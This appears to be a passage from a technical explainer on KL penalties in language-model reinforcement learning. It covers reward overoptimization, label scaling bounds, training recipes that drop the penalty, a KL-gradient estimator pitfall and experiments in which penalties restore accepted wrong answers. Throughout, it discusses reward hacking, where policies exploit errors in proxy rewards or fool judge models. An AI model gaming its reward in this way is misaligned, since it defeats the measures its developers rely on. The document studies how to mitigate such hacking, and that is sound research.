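Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in runs where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. At the same KL, a penalised policy had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one. This is expected in theory, because the exponential tilt has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL from π0. But gold reward depended only on the policy's KL from π0, so the extra proxy reward was all error. The penalty made gold reward level off sooner, which Gao and colleagues compared to early stopping.

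They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. PPO's built-in limit on each update, which also slows the growth of KL, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they did not know why. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the judge's scores were correct by definition.

Other experiments found large benefits from a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, got higher RLHF scores with a penalty than without one. These results are compatible with early stopping also working, because the experiments compared finished runs, in which the unpenalised policies had probably moved much further from π0. In the length example, a developer can reach the peak either by setting β to 0.2 or by stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment. Either way, the developer needs to know roughly where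 the peak is.

### How far the labels can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the number of labels. Their model assumes that true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons can then improve true reward by at most

σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

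where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part is the familiar bound for a normal distribution. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with log M, so ten times as many labels would justify about 2.3 more nats.

One study tested how the number of labelled comparisons, M, affects peak gold reward. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M did almost as well. Instead of reinforcement learning, the study used best-of-n sampling and reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt to imitate the exponential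 tilt.

Unlike the Bayesian derivation, this rule makes the penalty's strength depend on the number of labels, but it still sets one limit for all subjects.

Their proof uses a proxy that equals the average true reward given the comparisons. Any policy chosen using those comparisons then has equal expected true and proxy rewards, so optimising the proxy further cannot, on average, reduce true reward. Gold reward fell in the experiments because the trained reward models were not such averages. Computing such an average would require a correct prior over rewards, which nobody has for human preferences.

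Collecting fresh labels during training might help more than choosing a good stopping point. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each round, would add b · d · log k to the gold reward. They assume that a and b stay constant between rounds and that the distances from each round add up. They did not test the prediction.

### Recipes that weaken or drop the penalty

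Much recent work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses GRPO with a KL term in the training loss. *DAPO* (2025) removes the KL term from its objective, and *UloRL* (2025) does the same for models that write very long outputs. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the penalty in its formula but sets its coefficient, β, to zero.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports dropping the penalty because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies between domains, and that a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) also found that models solved more mathematics problems when the penalty coefficient β was lower.

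Other teams had trouble when the KL penalty was too weak or absent. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the performance of a model trained to judge responses collapsed on parts of the benchmarks, including chat and harmlessness, when β was too small. The model may have exploited its reward or lost skills that the reward did not measure. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term got worse during training when the only reward came at the end of a task. The KL term used in that paper measured divergence from the policy that had generated the latest batch of data, so it stabilised the updates but did not hold the model near π0.

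Shah and colleagues found a similar benefit in asynchronous training, where the model learns from responses written by older versions of itself. A penalty towards π0 with β = 0.005 stabilized otherwise unstable runs. They cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference policy closed the gap between training with and without the penalty.

If the reward has few errors to exploit, higher accuracy without a KL penalty is weak evidence that the penalty doesn't protect against such errors. Shah and colleagues compared each answer with the known correct one, so their experiments could hardly reveal reward hacking. The penalty is more useful when the judge is easy to fool, as in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, where it greatly reduced the hacking of a small judge model.

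### A KL term that is not the intended penalty

The KL term in some training code has a different effect from the one its formula suggests. Programs estimate the divergence from sampled responses, commonly with −log r or r − 1 − log r, where r is π0(y)/π(y). Both estimates average to KL(π ‖ π0) over the policy's responses, and the second usually varies less. But Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that a correct estimate of the divergence can give the wrong gradient. The divergence depends on π both through the ratio r and through which responses π produces. If developers put the estimate directly in the training loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the ratio.

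With the estimate −log r, the average gradient is then

E_π[∇ log π(y)] = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. The penalty adds noise and has no other effect. With r − 1 − log r, the average gradient is that of KL(π0 ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. Tang and Munos give the policy that is optimal under the swapped penalty:

π(y) = β · π0(y) / (λ − U(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Applied to the trick that scores 5 while everything else scores 0, the formula gives very different results from the exponential tilt.

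| β | Trick's share, intended penalty (1 in 1,000 under π0) | Intended penalty (1 in a million) | Swapped penalty (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.001% | 60% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.015% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 2.2% | 90% |

As in imitation training, this direction of the divergence barely discourages new behavior, so it makes almost no difference how rare the exploit is. These figures are only a guide to real training, where developers usually apply the estimate token by token. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient does not correspond to any standard divergence between whole responses.

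The mistake may not matter when the policy stays close to π0, because the two divergences are then nearly equal. Tang and Munos found little difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001. When they trained it to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, the policy had to change much more. The correct gradient brought it closer to the larger model, while the swapped gradient made little progress.

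Developers can also subtract the estimate from the reward, as they usually do with PPO. Shah and colleagues tested both placements on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log r | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| −log r | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| r − 1 − log r | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
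| r − 1 − log r | Loss | Swapped divergence for each token | Stable |

The method in the last row is the usual choice in GRPO, and it consistently gave lower accuracy than the one in the first. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, the correct version scored about 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction that multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the data-generating policy's probability, which supplies the missing part of the gradient.

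Results from GRPO with an uncorrected KL term are poor evidence about the KL penalty that the theorems analyze. The missing correction probably does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from their penalty, because they added it to the reward.

### When pulling towards π0 hurts

A penalty towards π0 can also restore mistakes that training would have removed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) demonstrated this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the number of checker errors fixed.

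Wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers before training, and the optimal penalised policy would keep that share at any β, because all accepted answers earn the same reward. Training without a penalty reduced the share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem. It raised the share to 16% on average when one wrong answer was accepted for all 64 problems, though the results varied widely between runs.

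Li and colleagues trace the difference to the weights that all the problems share. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is rejected lowers that answer's probability on the other problems too. If the answer is accepted on most problems, training raises its probability instead. When they gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

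A KL penalty counteracts both effects. In the case where each wrong answer was acceptable for one problem, raising β from 0 to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its level under π0 and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. A policy with that share could not have exceeded about 0.87 accuracy even if it produced only accepted answers. The rest of the loss came from the penalty also keeping some answers that the checker rejects.

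The same pull toward π0 could help in other settings. When GRPO was run on sampled answers without a penalty, the share of the universally accepted wrong answer rose by 66 percentage points, and returning to π0's proportions would have removed most of those errors. Whether the pull helps therefore depends on whether π0 has a better mix of right and wrong accepted answers than unpenalised training would produce, not on how unsure anyone is about the reward.

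Li and colleagues show that when two answers to the same problem earn equal reward, the basic policy-gradient method without a penalty widens the gap in favour of the one that is already more common, even without shared weights. If a correct solution starts out more common than an exploit, unpenalised training can therefore make the exploit rarer than it would be at the penalised optimum. If the exploit starts out more common, the penalty at least preserves the correct solution's share of accepted answers.

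The model is tiny, and Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers before reinforcement learning. The direction of the change also depended on the learning rate, and at the two highest rates even wrong answers accepted on only one problem became more common. Their β of 0.3 is also much larger than the 0.005 or less used in some of the experiments above. Nobody can yet infer from this how often a penalty restores bad behaviour in a full-sized language model, but the mechanism does not depend on an unusual reward.

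### Separating protection from less training

Researchers could test whether the penalty does more than end training early by saving checkpoints from runs at several values of β, including zero, and measuring true reward at each one. They would compare checkpoints with equal KL and also checkpoints with equal proxy reward, because KL alone is an unreliable measure of how hard a method has optimised. If the penalised policies have no higher true reward in either comparison, the penalty has no benefit over stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues made the equal-KL comparison for one pair of models. A repetition should cover several learning rates and use a KL term with the correct gradient.

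Planting errors in the reward model would make the test more informative. Researchers could give the same excessive score to two exploits, one rarer than good responses under π0 and one more common. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that early stopping could do better against the rare exploit and the penalty against the common one. Researchers could also test whether the pull towards π0 in particular matters by using a second reference policy that is as good as π0 and as far from the trained policy, but tends to produce different responses.

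The comparison should also account for how hard it is to choose when to stop. Researchers could choose β and the stopping step using the same number of expert labels for each, then apply both choices to new runs. They would need many new runs, because if reward hacking occurs in one run in five, a set of five runs will show none about a third of the time, and a set of twenty about 1% of the time.
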